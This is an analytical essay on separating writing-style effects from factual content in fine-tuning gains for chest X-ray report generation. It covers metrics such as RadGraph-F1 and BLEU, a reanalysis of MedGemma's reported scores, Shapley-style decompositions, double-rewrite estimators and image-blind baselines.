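# Writing style and correctness in measured gains from fine-tuning

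## How writing style enters a fine-tuning score

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a narrower set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. Developers judge the result by giving the model the same test before and after. When the task is to write something, such as a translation, a summary or a medical report, the test usually compares the model's text with one that a person wrote for the same case. A higher score can mean that the model makes more true statements or that it has picked up those people's writing style. Both can happen in the same training run, and a single score doesn't separate the two effects.

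Radiology is a good place to study the problem. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and writes a report, normally with a Findings section (what is visible) and an Impression section (what the findings mean). Hospitals write both sections differently. Developers often train a model on one hospital's reports and then test it on other reports from the same hospital, so a model that has learned that hospital's writing style has an advantage unrelated to reading X-rays.

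### Training on examples and measuring the gain

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large and mixed body of text. Post-training is any training after that. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): developers collect example inputs with example outputs and train the model to reproduce the outputs word by word. For an X-ray x and a radiologist's report with the words y₁, y₂, …, y_T, SFT lowers the quantity

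L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the model's probability for each word, given the image and the words before it. L is small when the radiologist's actual wording is likely under the model. The sum has one term per word and no separate term for truth. If the model expects "pneumothorax" (air around the lung) where the radiologist wrote "effusion" (fluid around it), L goes up. L also goes up if the model expects "enlarged cardiac silhouette" where the radiologist wrote "cardiomegaly", although the two phrases are near-synonyms for a big heart. Training works on both differences at once. The phrasing is probably the easier one to learn, since the same phrases recur in thousands of reports.

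In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. This procedure doesn't force the model to copy anyone's wording unless the reward measures resemblance to a human text.

Developers test the model on cases they kept out of training. They score each report it writes by comparing it with the reference, which is the report a radiologist wrote for that case. The gain is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it, on the same test.

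References reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, worked with a board-certified radiologist to develop a taxonomy of reporting conventions for chest X-rays. Reports differ in organisation, with some using anatomical headings and bullet points and others continuous prose. They differ in completeness, since some radiologists list every normal structure and others mention only what is wrong. They also differ in granularity ("cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55" or "mild cardiomegaly") and in language (a shadow may be "worrisome for" or "concerning for" cancer).

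All of these are mostly matters of style, if style means everything about a text that can change without changing a competent reader's conclusions or actions. Content is what the text claims about the case, which someone could check against the image or the patient's later course.

### How the metrics compare two texts

A metric turns an output and its reference into a number. The table groups metrics into the families that Jeong and colleagues use, except that BERTScore has its own row.

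| Family | Examples | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | BLEU, ROUGE | BLEU measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both texts have in the same order, gaps allowed. |
| Embeddings | BERTScore | A language model turns each word into a vector that reflects its meaning in context, and the metric pairs each vector with the closest one in the other text. |
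| Disease labels | CheXbert-F1 | A classifier reads both texts and marks which of up to 14 conditions each one reports. The score is the agreement between the marks. |
| Clinical entities and relations | RadGraph-F1 | A trained extractor pulls out body parts, observations and the links between them. The score is the overlap between the two sets. |
| Composites | RadCliQ | A formula combines several other metrics, with weights fitted to the errors that radiologists counted. Lower is better. |
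| LLM judges | GREEN, CRIMSON | A large language model reads both texts and grades the differences. |

The "F1" in several of these names is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the output's items that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's items that are also in the output. If the output has *a* items, the reference has *b*, and they share *m*, then F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*). F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

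*ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for X-ray report generation, divides its metrics into "lexical" and "clinical" ones. The clinical metrics also start from the reference report's text, so they don't measure medical content independently of the prose. The choice of metric type can also change which model scores higher. In *PaliGemma 2*, Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a general vision-language model from Google on chest X-ray reports. Their 10-billion-parameter version beat an earlier Google model, Med-Gemini-2D, by 29.5 to 24.4 on RadGraph-F1, a clinical metric. It scored lower, 15.0 to 20.5, on BLEU-4, a lexical metric that counts shared sequences of up to four words.

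### One output against two references

Suppose a model looks at a normal X-ray and writes: "The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion." That is nine words. One radiologist's reference for the same image might be "Lungs are clear. No pleural effusion." Another radiologist, at a hospital with terser habits, might write "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality." (The example is a slightly trimmed version of one by Jeong and colleagues, whose first reference also rules out a pneumothorax.)

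| Reference | Words in reference | Words shared with output | F1 on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs are clear. No pleural effusion. | 6 | 6 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| No acute cardiothoracic abnormality. | 4 | 1 ("no") | 2/13 = 0.15 |

Both rows have the same output and the same patient, but the score falls by four fifths. BLEU-2, which is based on matching single words and pairs of neighbouring words, falls further. Against the first reference, six of the output's nine words and four of its eight word pairs match, giving √(6/9 × 4/8) ≈ 0.58. Against the second, no pair matches, so the score is zero.

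Counting shared words can also give a false report a high score if its style matches the reference. For example, "Lungs are clear. Large pleural effusion." is false but written in the first radiologist's style. It has six words and shares five of them with the first reference, so its F1 is 10/12, or 0.83, slightly more than the 0.80 for the true report. A model could gain three points here by replacing the true report with this false one.

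RadGraph-F1 would fix some of this. It ignores filler such as "there is", and it treats an absent effusion and a present one as different observations, so the false report would lose points. On a hand count of the entities, the true report would match the first reference completely but match nothing in the second, because "lungs", "clear", "pleural" and "effusion" have no counterpart among "acute", "cardiothoracic" and "abnormality". The score would still depend on which normal findings the writer chose to name, even with the differences in grammar removed.

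After enough fine-tuning on the second hospital's reports, the model writes "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality" for normal X-rays. Its word score on this image rises from 0.15 to 1.00, even though what it can detect in an X-ray hasn't changed.

The two texts carry "the same clinical message" for a routine X-ray, where either would lead a doctor to do nothing, but they may not when the referring doctor has asked something specific. The sample case in ReXrank is a woman in her seventies with nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain, and the request is to look for free air, which can be a sign of a perforated bowel. For her, "no free air" is a pertinent negative, an absence that matters because the doctor asked about it. A report that leaves it out has lost content, even if the omission is the local habit. So some of what looks like style in a set of references affects the content for some patients.

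### The MedGemma scores

Google's developers named style as a cause of the score for MedGemma, a family of open medical models released in 2025. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it from Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose open model. The version discussed here has four billion parameters (4B), takes images and text as input, and outputs text.

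The team first adapted the image encoder to medical pictures, then continued Gemma 3's pretraining on a mixture with a 10% weight on medical images and their texts. These included 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. This produced the "pretrained" checkpoint, or saved state of the model. The team then post-trained the model with distillation, in which it learns to match a larger model's word probabilities, and RL on medical images with text, again including MIMIC-CXR. This produced the "instruction-tuned" checkpoint, which answers requests like a chat assistant.

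"Pretrained" is therefore slightly misleading. This checkpoint had already trained on the Boston reports, for about five passes through the medical mixture, and the team chose it partly for its validation score on chest X-ray report generation. In a table in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the model's successor, Google describes the same kind of continued pretraining as supervised fine-tuning of the language model. This training is post-training by the definitions used here, and it teaches the model the hospital's style.

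Sellergren and colleagues measured report generation on the pretrained checkpoint rather than the post-trained one because of "the sensitivity to reporting style of metrics like RadGraph F1". They wrote that the pretrained checkpoint could follow the style of MIMIC-CXR, while the post-trained one's style was closer to that of the original Gemma 3. On 912 test images, the pretrained checkpoint got a RadGraph-F1 of 29.5 for generating both the Findings and the Impression.

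They then ran a fine-tuning demonstration, using SFT to train the model to complete the Findings and Impression as the Boston radiologists had written them, given the image and the indication (the reason for the exam). They tried three learning rates, trained for one pass through the data, and kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. They were fairly direct that style was one aim of the training. A developer can choose between SFT and RL for most tasks, they noted, but MIMIC-CXR report generation was the only one of their demonstrations that strictly required SFT, "in order to capture the implicit reporting style".

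The fine-tuned model scored 30.3. The team reported this as a new best, just ahead of the 30.0 scored by MedVersa, another group's model, but cautioned that papers differ in which test cases they include. Google Research's launch announcement, *MedGemma*, gives the same score as an example of how well the model adapts.

The results table lists 29.5 under "out-of-box" and 30.3 under "fine-tuned". The 0.8-point difference does not measure the gain from fine-tuning, because 29.5 is the pretrained checkpoint's score and the fine-tuning started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint.

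The technical report has no score for the instruction-tuned checkpoint. Its appendix repeats the 29.5, adds 27.0 for a 27B model, and labels both as pretrained. The missing figures are in Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the documentation for people who download the model.

| Checkpoint | RadGraph-F1 on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained (has trained on MIMIC-CXR reports) | 29.5 |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 21.9 |
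| 4B, instruction-tuned, then SFT on MIMIC-CXR reports | 30.3 |
| 27B, pretrained (not released) | 27.0 |
| 27B, instruction-tuned | 21.3 |

The like-for-like gain is 8.4 points, from 21.9 to 30.3, about ten times the gain suggested by the published pair of scores. This assumes that the instruction-tuned model was tested on the same images, which Google doesn't state explicitly. Post-training had lowered the 4B model's score by 7.6 points, and SFT on the hospital's reports recovered those points and added another 0.8. Post-training also lowered the 27B model's score, by 5.7 points.

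Google attributes the lower scores to differences in reporting style from the MIMIC reports. If that is the whole explanation, roughly nine tenths of the 8.4-point gain comes from recovering a style the model had before. I don't think that fraction is reliable enough for developers to quote.

The calculation assumes that the pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints identify findings in X-rays equally well and differ only in how they write. Google published no experiment that holds the findings fixed and varies only the writing style. RL may have changed which abnormalities the model detects or how readily it mentions a doubtful one. SFT on X-rays with reports can teach a model to recognize abnormalities as well as how to describe them.

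The successor's results allow a rough check because they also score the same models on a simpler task, where house style matters much less. Google asked each model whether an image showed one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion, and compared the answers with labels that radiologists had adjudicated.

| Model | F1 on five conditions | RadGraph-F1 on reports |
|---|---|---|
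| MedGemma 1 4B | 88.9 | 21.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 89.5 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 20.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro are general-purpose Google models. Flash did slightly better than Pro on the five conditions but got about a third of Pro's score on reports. Between the two MedGemma versions, recognition rose by 0.6 points and the report score by 5.3. Differences in recognising the five conditions can hardly explain such large gaps in report scores. But a report also covers tubes, fractures, and the location and severity of each finding, and a model could improve on those without getting better at recognising the five conditions. Google also changed its prompts between versions and noted that prompts sometimes had a significant effect. The comparison makes it plausible that style has a large effect on report scores, but doesn't measure that effect.

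The same results again mix checkpoints. They list MedGemma 1 at 21.9 for the 4B model and 27.0 for the 27B model, but according to the model card, the first score is from an instruction-tuned checkpoint and the second from a pretrained one. This makes the larger model look clearly better at writing reports, although the smaller one scores higher when both are pretrained (29.5 to 27.0) and when both are instruction-tuned (21.9 to 21.3).

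MedGemma 1.5 also shows how RL can teach a model the wording of reference texts. For pathology slides, Google used ROUGE-L, computed against the pathologists' texts, as both the RL reward and the test metric. The score rose from 2.2 for MedGemma 1 4B to 49.4. Some of that rise is surely real skill, since the older model had trained on small patches of tissue and not on whole slides. But matching the pathologists' wording raised both the reward in training and the score on the test.

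A lower-scoring report isn't necessarily worse to read. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) used the instruction-tuned 27B model on MIMIC-CXR after a preliminary inspection found it "more coherent and precise" than the pretrained checkpoint. This preference is the reverse of the models' order by RadGraph-F1 score. However, it is an informal judgement without numbers, and it may partly reflect model size, because Google released a pretrained checkpoint only in the 4B size.

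### One radiologist's reading

Sellergren and colleagues also had a US board-certified cardiothoracic radiologist compare the model's report with the original for 306 cases, with the X-ray on screen. The radiologist used a five-step scale. At one end, only the AI report would lead to correct treatment, and at the other, only the original would. In the middle steps, both would lead to the same correct treatment, and the rating depended on which captured more of the relevant findings. A separate category covered cases where neither report would lead to correct treatment.

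In 81% of cases, the model's report would have led to the same clinical decision as the original or a better one. The radiologist rated the model's report as equal or superior to the original in 68% of normal studies and 49% of abnormal ones. The 81% figure is higher apparently because it includes reports that missed something relevant without changing the treatment.

The radiologist judged both reports against the image, which RadGraph-F1 can't do, so the model's report could be rated higher where the original had an error or an omission. The scale didn't count differences in phrasing alone. But there was only one reader, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The reader also knew which report came from the AI, which could have pushed the ratings either way, even though the team asked for neutrality.

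Some evidence suggests that RadGraph-F1 rises with report quality. In a similar earlier study, a smaller share of the larger Med-Gemini model's reports, 73%, would have led to the same or a better decision, and its RadGraph-F1 was also lower, at 24.4. This evidence is limited because it compares only two models, from two different studies.

The radiologist's review is of limited use for judging what fine-tuning added, mainly because it covered only reports from the pretrained checkpoint, which scored 29.5. Google published no such review for the instruction-tuned model (21.9) or the fine-tuned model (30.3), so there is no published human assessment of the 8.4-point gain between them.

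## Dividing a gain into style and content

Splitting MedGemma's 8.4-point gain, from 21.9 to 30.3, into style and content requires two more scores. One is for the old model's findings written in the hospital's style, and the other is for the new model's findings written in the old style. Neither model produces such texts by itself, so researchers have to make them by rewriting reports. Much of the difficulty in measuring style comes from this rewriting.

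### Four scores and two orders

Let S(c, s) be the average score of a set of reports with content c and style s, always against the same references. The subscript 0 stands for the model before fine-tuning and 1 for the model after it. The gain is then

G = S(c₁, s₁) − S(c₀, s₀)

The four scores below are invented.

| | Old style (s₀) | House style (s₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Old content (c₀) | 0.20 | 0.27 |
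| New content (c₁) | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The style share is the part of the 0.10 gain that would remain if only the style had changed. Starting from the old model, changing to the house style first raises the score from 0.20 to 0.27, so style accounts for 0.07 and content for the remaining 0.03. Changing the content first raises the score from 0.20 to 0.22, and changing the style then adds 0.08. With the same four scores, the style share is 70% of the gain if the style changes first and 80% if the content does.

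The two answers differ by the interaction term:

I = S(c₁, s₁) − S(c₁, s₀) − S(c₀, s₁) + S(c₀, s₀) = 0.30 − 0.22 − 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.01

Here the house style raises the score slightly more with the new content than with the old. This is expected from a metric that counts matching phrases, because using the reference's phrase for an effusion raises the score only if the model has detected the effusion.

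In *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, Naszodi (2021) prefers to report the joint effect of two factors separately. She compares the problem to instant coffee, which takes both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the pleasure of the drink to whichever went into the cup last. Reported this way, the gain here is 0.07 for style, 0.02 for content and 0.01 for the two together.

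The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, instead averages over the possible orders:

style share = ½ [S(c₀, s₁) − S(c₀, s₀)] + ½ [S(c₁, s₁) − S(c₁, s₀)] = ½ (0.07 + 0.08) = 0.075

Content gets 0.025, and each factor receives half of the interaction. The shares always add up to the whole gain, a property that *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses to explain why a forecast changed between two runs. The method can handle more than two factors, but the work grows quickly. Splitting style into organisation, completeness, granularity and language, with content as a fifth factor, gives 120 possible orders and requires scores for 32 combinations.

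Averaging over the orders is a convention. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) derives it from general principles and notes that theory gives no reason to prefer one order over another. But an average can hide an important disagreement between orders. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in comparisons between groups of people. In one set of intensive-care patients, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference group, they accounted for −0.7 points, which has the opposite sign but is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

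With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in this way in 27 of 139 subsets of the data, but only 2 of these reversals were significant at the 5% level. With a pretrained transformer, this happened in 76 subsets, and 19 of the reversals were significant. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to report both directions.

The same could happen with a fine-tuned model. If, in the invented example, the old content in the house style had scored 0.18, the style share would be −0.02 in one order and 0.08 in the other, and the average, 0.03, would describe neither. The first figure is how much the old model's score would have changed if it had learned only the house style. The second is how much the new model's score would drop if it went back to its old way of writing.

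### What a rewriting test assumes

*Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) divides a score gap into style and content, though the gap is between groups of students rather than versions of a model. Kunievsky and Pertusi used 20,759 persuasive essays by American school students. On a scale of 1 to 6, richer students scored 0.67 points higher on average than poorer ones. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrote each essay at six levels of writing quality, with instructions to keep the argument. Human graders never saw the rewrites, so Kunievsky and Pertusi trained a model on the human grades and used it to predict scores for the rewrites.

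Averaging over an essay's rewrites puts every student's argument into the same mix of styles. The gap that remained in those averages was the content part, 69% of the total. Style made up 26%, and differences in how the two groups' essays were graded made up the other 5%. (A fine-tuning gain has no such third part as long as the same metric scores both models.)

Their main calculation assumes that the score is a sum, S(c, s) = θ(c) + ρ(s), with no interaction between content and style. It also assumes that each type of rewrite shifts the score by the same amount on average, whatever the essay argues. They offer an alternative that needs neither assumption. It passes every text through one rewriter T that produces a neutral style, and counts the remaining gap in score as the content part. For a fine-tuned model, that would be S(T(new reports)) − S(T(old reports)). The result depends on the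 neutral style chosen. In the invented example, the content part is 0.02 if T writes in the old style and 0.03 if it writes in the house style.

Any test of this kind needs the rewriter to keep the content. Kunievsky and Pertusi had GPT-4o compare each rewrite with its original and discard those that changed the substance, which removed between 0.19% and 3.96% of the texts, depending on the target level. These low rates are encouraging, but GPT-4o was checking its own rewrites. In the sample they print, Kunievsky and Pertusi highlight some edits as restructuring of the argument, which is a borderline case of style.

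Each style must also be able to express each content. A rewriter can turn "cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55" into "mild cardiomegaly", but it can't do the reverse without making up a measurement. Jeong and colleagues skip a rewrite when it would require inventing facts. This is sensible, but the result then covers only the reports that could be rewritten. A rewrite can also keep the overall meaning but lose details, and *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) gives the example of turning expert prose into lay prose.

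The last assumption is that the metric doesn't react to traces of the rewriter, such as its favourite phrases or tidier punctuation. If it does, those traces raise or lower the score of a rewritten report even though they came from neither model. Small traces can greatly affect an automatic score. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) tested software that judges whether a machine wrote a text. Removing the markers for bold and italic type changed which lines the software's preprocessing treated as headings, which turned a confident verdict of "machine" into "human". Report metrics do a different job, but they also depend on preprocessing.

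### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a correction for such traces. They wanted to measure how much one attribute of a chatbot's answer, such as its length or positive tone, affects the score it gets from a reward model. Reward models stand in for human preferences during training. Comparing scores before and after a language model changes the attribute doesn't isolate that attribute's effect, because the language model also changes other things. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction was.

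They solve this by rewriting the text a second time, to reverse the first rewrite, and comparing the two rewritten versions with each other. Both have been through the rewriter, so both should carry its traces.

The estimator needs only a function that scores texts, so it can be applied to report metrics. Let Re(y, 1) be report y rewritten into the house style and Re(y, 0) the same report rewritten into the old style. For a report from the old model, the effect of style is

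δ = S(Re(y, 1)) − S(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and for a report from the fine-tuned model, which is already in the house style, it is

δ = S(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − S(Re(y, 0))

Suppose, in the invented example, that the rewriter's polish adds 0.02 to every text it touches.

| | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.20 | 0.29 (house style) | 0.22 (old style) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
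| Fine-tuned model | 0.30 | 0.24 (old style) | 0.32 (house style) | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Two rewrites recover the true style shares for the two orders, 0.07 and 0.08, whereas one rewrite gives 0.09 and 0.06. With equal numbers of reports from each model, the overall average is 0.075, the same as the Shapley split.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they could be fairly sure of the right answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score but the first letter shouldn't affect it, so the true effect of starting with a vowel is about zero. As the typos became more frequent, a plain comparison of the two groups of reviews showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate did too, because GPT-4o fixed the typos while changing the opening. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

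In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the scorer and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The plain comparison showed a large effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but gradually fell, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change. On real reward models, the method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the plain comparison did, so some of the well-known "length bias" of these models may come from how people measured it.

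Reber and colleagues also proved that the estimator is right on average if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score independently of everything else in the text. They present the proof mainly to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

For radiology reports, both conditions are doubtful. If the house style is terse, rewriting a report into it removes phrases such as "no pneumothorax, no pleural effusion", and a model rewriting it back has to guess which absences the original listed. The side effects therefore differ by direction and don't cancel. There is some evidence that language models are worse at removing an attribute than at adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a judge model rated ordinary rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and at 7.97 when they removed one. A second judge model gave 9.44 and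 8.43. These ratings cover the quality of the whole rewrite, so they don't show how much of the shortfall came from unwanted changes. A rewriter that loses more detail on every pass would also break the first condition, because text rewritten twice would have lost more than text rewritten once.

The second condition is hard to meet with metrics that count word sequences. A stray synonym from the rewriter can break up to four of BLEU-4's four-word matches in a report that follows the reference closely, but it has no effect in a report that had no matches there. The same side effect therefore changes the score by a different amount in each style, and rewriting twice doesn't remove this difference. Metrics that extract findings should be less affected, provided that the extractor recognizes the synonym.

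The method can also fail if the attribute makes no sense for the text. Reber and colleagues asked for a change of sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, and after two rewrites the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They check samples by hand for such cases and acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective.

### Where style becomes content

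The formulas treat c and s as separate quantities, but leaving out the phrase "no free air" can be a matter of style for one patient and content for another. The same is true of other features. The examples below are illustrations and don't come from a study.

| Feature | A case where it is style | A case where it is content |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | A shadow is "worrisome for" or "concerning for" cancer. The patient gets a CT scan either way. | "Pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia or partial lung collapse". The doctor may now hold back antibiotics. |
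| Pertinent negatives | After a lung biopsy, which can let air leak out around the lung, one report has "no pneumothorax" and another "pneumothorax is absent". | One report after the biopsy has "no pneumothorax" and another doesn't mention it. The doctor can't tell whether it is safe to send the patient home. |
| Level of detail | "Right lung nodule" or "right upper lobe nodule", when a CT scan is already booked. | "Small nodule" or "9 mm nodule", when the size decides how soon to scan again. |
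| Omitted normal findings | A check on a feeding tube's position leaves out the normal bones. | A follow-up X-ray for pneumonia leaves out the lungs. Silence could mean that they have cleared or that nobody commented. |

Nobody can sort such cases into style and content by the wording alone. Jeong and colleagues ask radiologists whether a treating physician who read either version would find the same things and make the same decisions. The test is workable, but its answer still depends on what the physician wanted to know.

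Changing one word can also reverse a finding, as *RadSEM* (2026) points out with the examples "no effusion" and "effusion" or "left" and "right". The paper proposes a metric that compares reports finding by finding and lets a broad statement in one report match several specific ones in the other. That tolerance is helpful for the booked CT scan in the table, but it is harmful for the 9 mm nodule unless the metric also takes the clinical question into account.

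### Should style count at all?

Many metric designers regard style as a nuisance. *CTest-Metric* (2026), a framework for testing metrics on CT reports, requires a clinically grounded metric to be insensitive to writing style and sensitive to subtle factual errors. The argument is that a missed tumour harms the patient however the report is worded, and that credit for one hospital's phrasing does not help a second hospital judge how well the model will work there.

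Style may also be easy to add later. *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (Li, Renner and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Yan and others in which one model extracted the findings and a second model, without any further training, wrote them up after seeing a few examples of a radiologist's reports. In more than 75% of cases, people couldn't tell the results from real reports. If a few examples are enough, developers have little reason to reward style in the score they use to choose a model.

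Li and colleagues themselves defend the opposite view, that conformity is part of a report's quality. A report with all the right facts can still slow a doctor down if it contains too much hedging or its sections are in an unusual order, and doctors may stop trusting a system that writes strangely. They note that failure to communicate results clearly is among the three most common grounds for malpractice suits against radiologists. On this view, a metric that excludes style fails to measure part of a radiologist's job.

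They acted on this by fine-tuning MedGemma 4B on 25,245 X-rays and reports from Stanford, with written style rules in the prompt. BLEU-4 rose from 0.006 to 0.308 and ROUGE-L from 0.171 to 0.484. The original model scored low because its reports lacked the expected sections, and Li and colleagues read the gains as evidence of style alignment, not better accuracy. That reading is plausible, especially for such a large jump from near zero. But they measured only S(c₀, s₀) and S(c₁, s₁), and the training included images, so the content may have changed too. No radiologists read the reports, so the study doesn't show that the new style helps anyone.

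The case for conformity is strongest where a convention helps the reader, such as a fixed order of sections. The case is much weaker for habits of wording, such as writing "cardiomegaly" where another hospital writes "enlarged cardiac silhouette". The malpractice figures are about unclear reports, and a report can be clear without using a hospital's exact phrases. Even someone who wants to reward conformity has a reason to measure it separately, since a single score would let good phrasing make up for a missed finding.

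A more basic objection is that style and content can't be fully separated, in which case S(c, s) describes something that doesn't quite exist. Some early systems for text style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style, tried to store style and content in separate parts of a model's internal representation. According to *DRAG* (2021), Lample and others found in 2018 that such systems hadn't separated the two very well, and a review, *Text Style Transfer* (2020), considered it unclear whether they could. More recently, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports that style embeddings, vectors meant to capture only how a text is written, still contain a lot of information about its content.

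Classifiers have a similar weakness. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise the style of different Bible translations and varied how many verses the styles shared. Models trained with little overlap did worse without the content clues, so they had partly been recognising the verses. Models trained with more overlap relied less on content. This gives some support to both sides, because style and content are entangled in texts as people normally collect them, but texts that express the same content in several styles allow a good deal of separation.

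Rewriting tests need a check that the content has survived. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) compared automatic checks with human ratings. On existing data, ordinary similarity metrics looked good. BERTScore's average correlation with people's judgements was 0.69, slightly above the 0.64 for Llama 3, a language model told which style change to expect.

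They suspected that this was an accident of the data, in which good rewrites happened to stay close to the original wording. So they built 500 test samples without this pattern. For each source sentence, one rewrite changed the style a lot but kept the content, while the other stayed close to the original wording but introduced an error. In one faulty rewrite, China's president had lunch with the Brazilian first lady instead of the Brazilian president.

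| Check | Existing data | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3, told the style | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On the new set, BLEU tended to score the rewrites with errors higher. The test is deliberately harsh, and some of its tasks, such as making a headline more positive, would count as changing the content of a medical report. But the pattern also held for making informal sentences formal, which is closer to a change of house style. On that task BLEU scored −0.21, BERTScore 0.25 and Llama 3 0.88. Filtering rewritten reports by text similarity will tend to discard the largest style changes and keep small factual errors, and both mistakes distort the style share. A language model given the intended change is a much better filter, but radiologists still need to check its judgements of medical reports.

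A style share can still be measured. Despite the failures to separate style inside a model's representation, a radiologist can confirm that two particular reports mean the same thing. This is usually easy for synonyms and headings but not for the cases in the clinical table, where an evaluator can calculate the split twice, counting the disputed differences first as style and then as content. If those differences accounted for 0.02 of the invented gain in either order, the style share would be 0.07 to 0.08 when they are counted as style and 0.05 to 0.06 when they are counted as content.

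## Reports written without the image, and metrics that count findings

A rewriting test requires changing a report's style without changing its content, which is hard to do cleanly. A simpler check is an image-blind baseline, in which a developer takes a common normal report from the hospital's own files, such as "The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. No pneumothorax or pleural effusion", and submits it for every X-ray in the test set. Its style is right because local radiologists wrote it, and much of it is true because most sentences in most reports describe something normal. A model could earn the same score by copying the local style and reporting every patient as healthy.

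### Scores without an image

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, trained a small language model called Noise-RNN on reports alone and had it generate text without any X-ray. The table compares it with some of their other systems on MIMIC-CXR. Label accuracy is the agreement with the reference on 14 categories, mostly diseases, according to an automatic labeller.

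| System | Uses the image | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every patient healthy | No | – | – | 0.828 |
| Noise-RNN | No | 0.272 | 0.074 | 0.803 |
| Report of the most similar training X-ray | Yes | 0.244 | 0.057 | 0.818 |
| Model fine-tuned with RL on a text metric | Yes | 0.307 | 0.104 | 0.834 |
| Same model fine-tuned with RL on disease labels | Yes | 0.284 | 0.094 | 0.868 |

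Noise-RNN reached 89% of the best ROUGE-L score without any images. It also beat the system that looked up the most similar X-ray, probably because the details in a real report about one patient rarely fit another.

The last two rows show how much the choice of reward matters in fine-tuning. With a text metric as the reward (CIDEr, which counts shared phrases and gives less weight to very common ones), the model got the best text scores in the table, but its label accuracy was only 0.006 above that of calling everyone healthy. With disease labels as the reward, accuracy rose to 0.868 and the text scores fell. The model also became less likely to name diseases, and its average recall across the categories was 0.126, against 0.209 for the version trained on the text metric.

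A year later, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) tested an even simpler baseline in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*. They used IU X-ray, a public collection from Indiana University in which about 76% of the sentences describe no abnormality, and assembled one report from common normal sentences to use for every patient. This report had an average BLEU of 0.289 and a ROUGE-L of 0.357, compared with 0.310 and 0.380 for the best published model they listed. They copied the published scores from the original papers, so the test cases may differ somewhat. The constant report's AUC, which measures how well a system separates patients with a disease from those without it, was 0.500, the same as guessing.

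In one of their examples, the patient has an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs. A constant report calls the heart normal and the lungs clear, and correctly rules out a pneumothorax and an effusion. Two of its three sentences are wrong, but it still gets a ROUGE-L of 0.676.

Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, found the same problem with diagnostic accuracy. On IU X-ray, a model that never saw the image scored 0.91, and the image-captioning model Show, Attend and Tell scored 0.877. When they shuffled the captioning model's reports among the patients, its accuracy fell only to 0.862, which was not a statistically significant drop.

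Shuffling is a useful control because it keeps every sentence the model wrote and breaks only the link between report and patient. A developer could separately shuffle the reports from before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the ordinary score rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and the shuffled score from 0.14 to 0.21. Then 0.07 of the 0.10 gain doesn't depend on which patient the report is about. Most of that is probably style, but some may come from learning how common each disease is at the hospital. The other 0.03 depends on the patient and includes both content and any interaction between style and content.

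### How RadMatch counts errors

These early comparisons are flawed because their text metrics reward matching words and their accuracy figures reward calling people healthy. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), from the Paris company Raidium, introduces a three-stage metric that counts clinical errors and ignores most differences in style.

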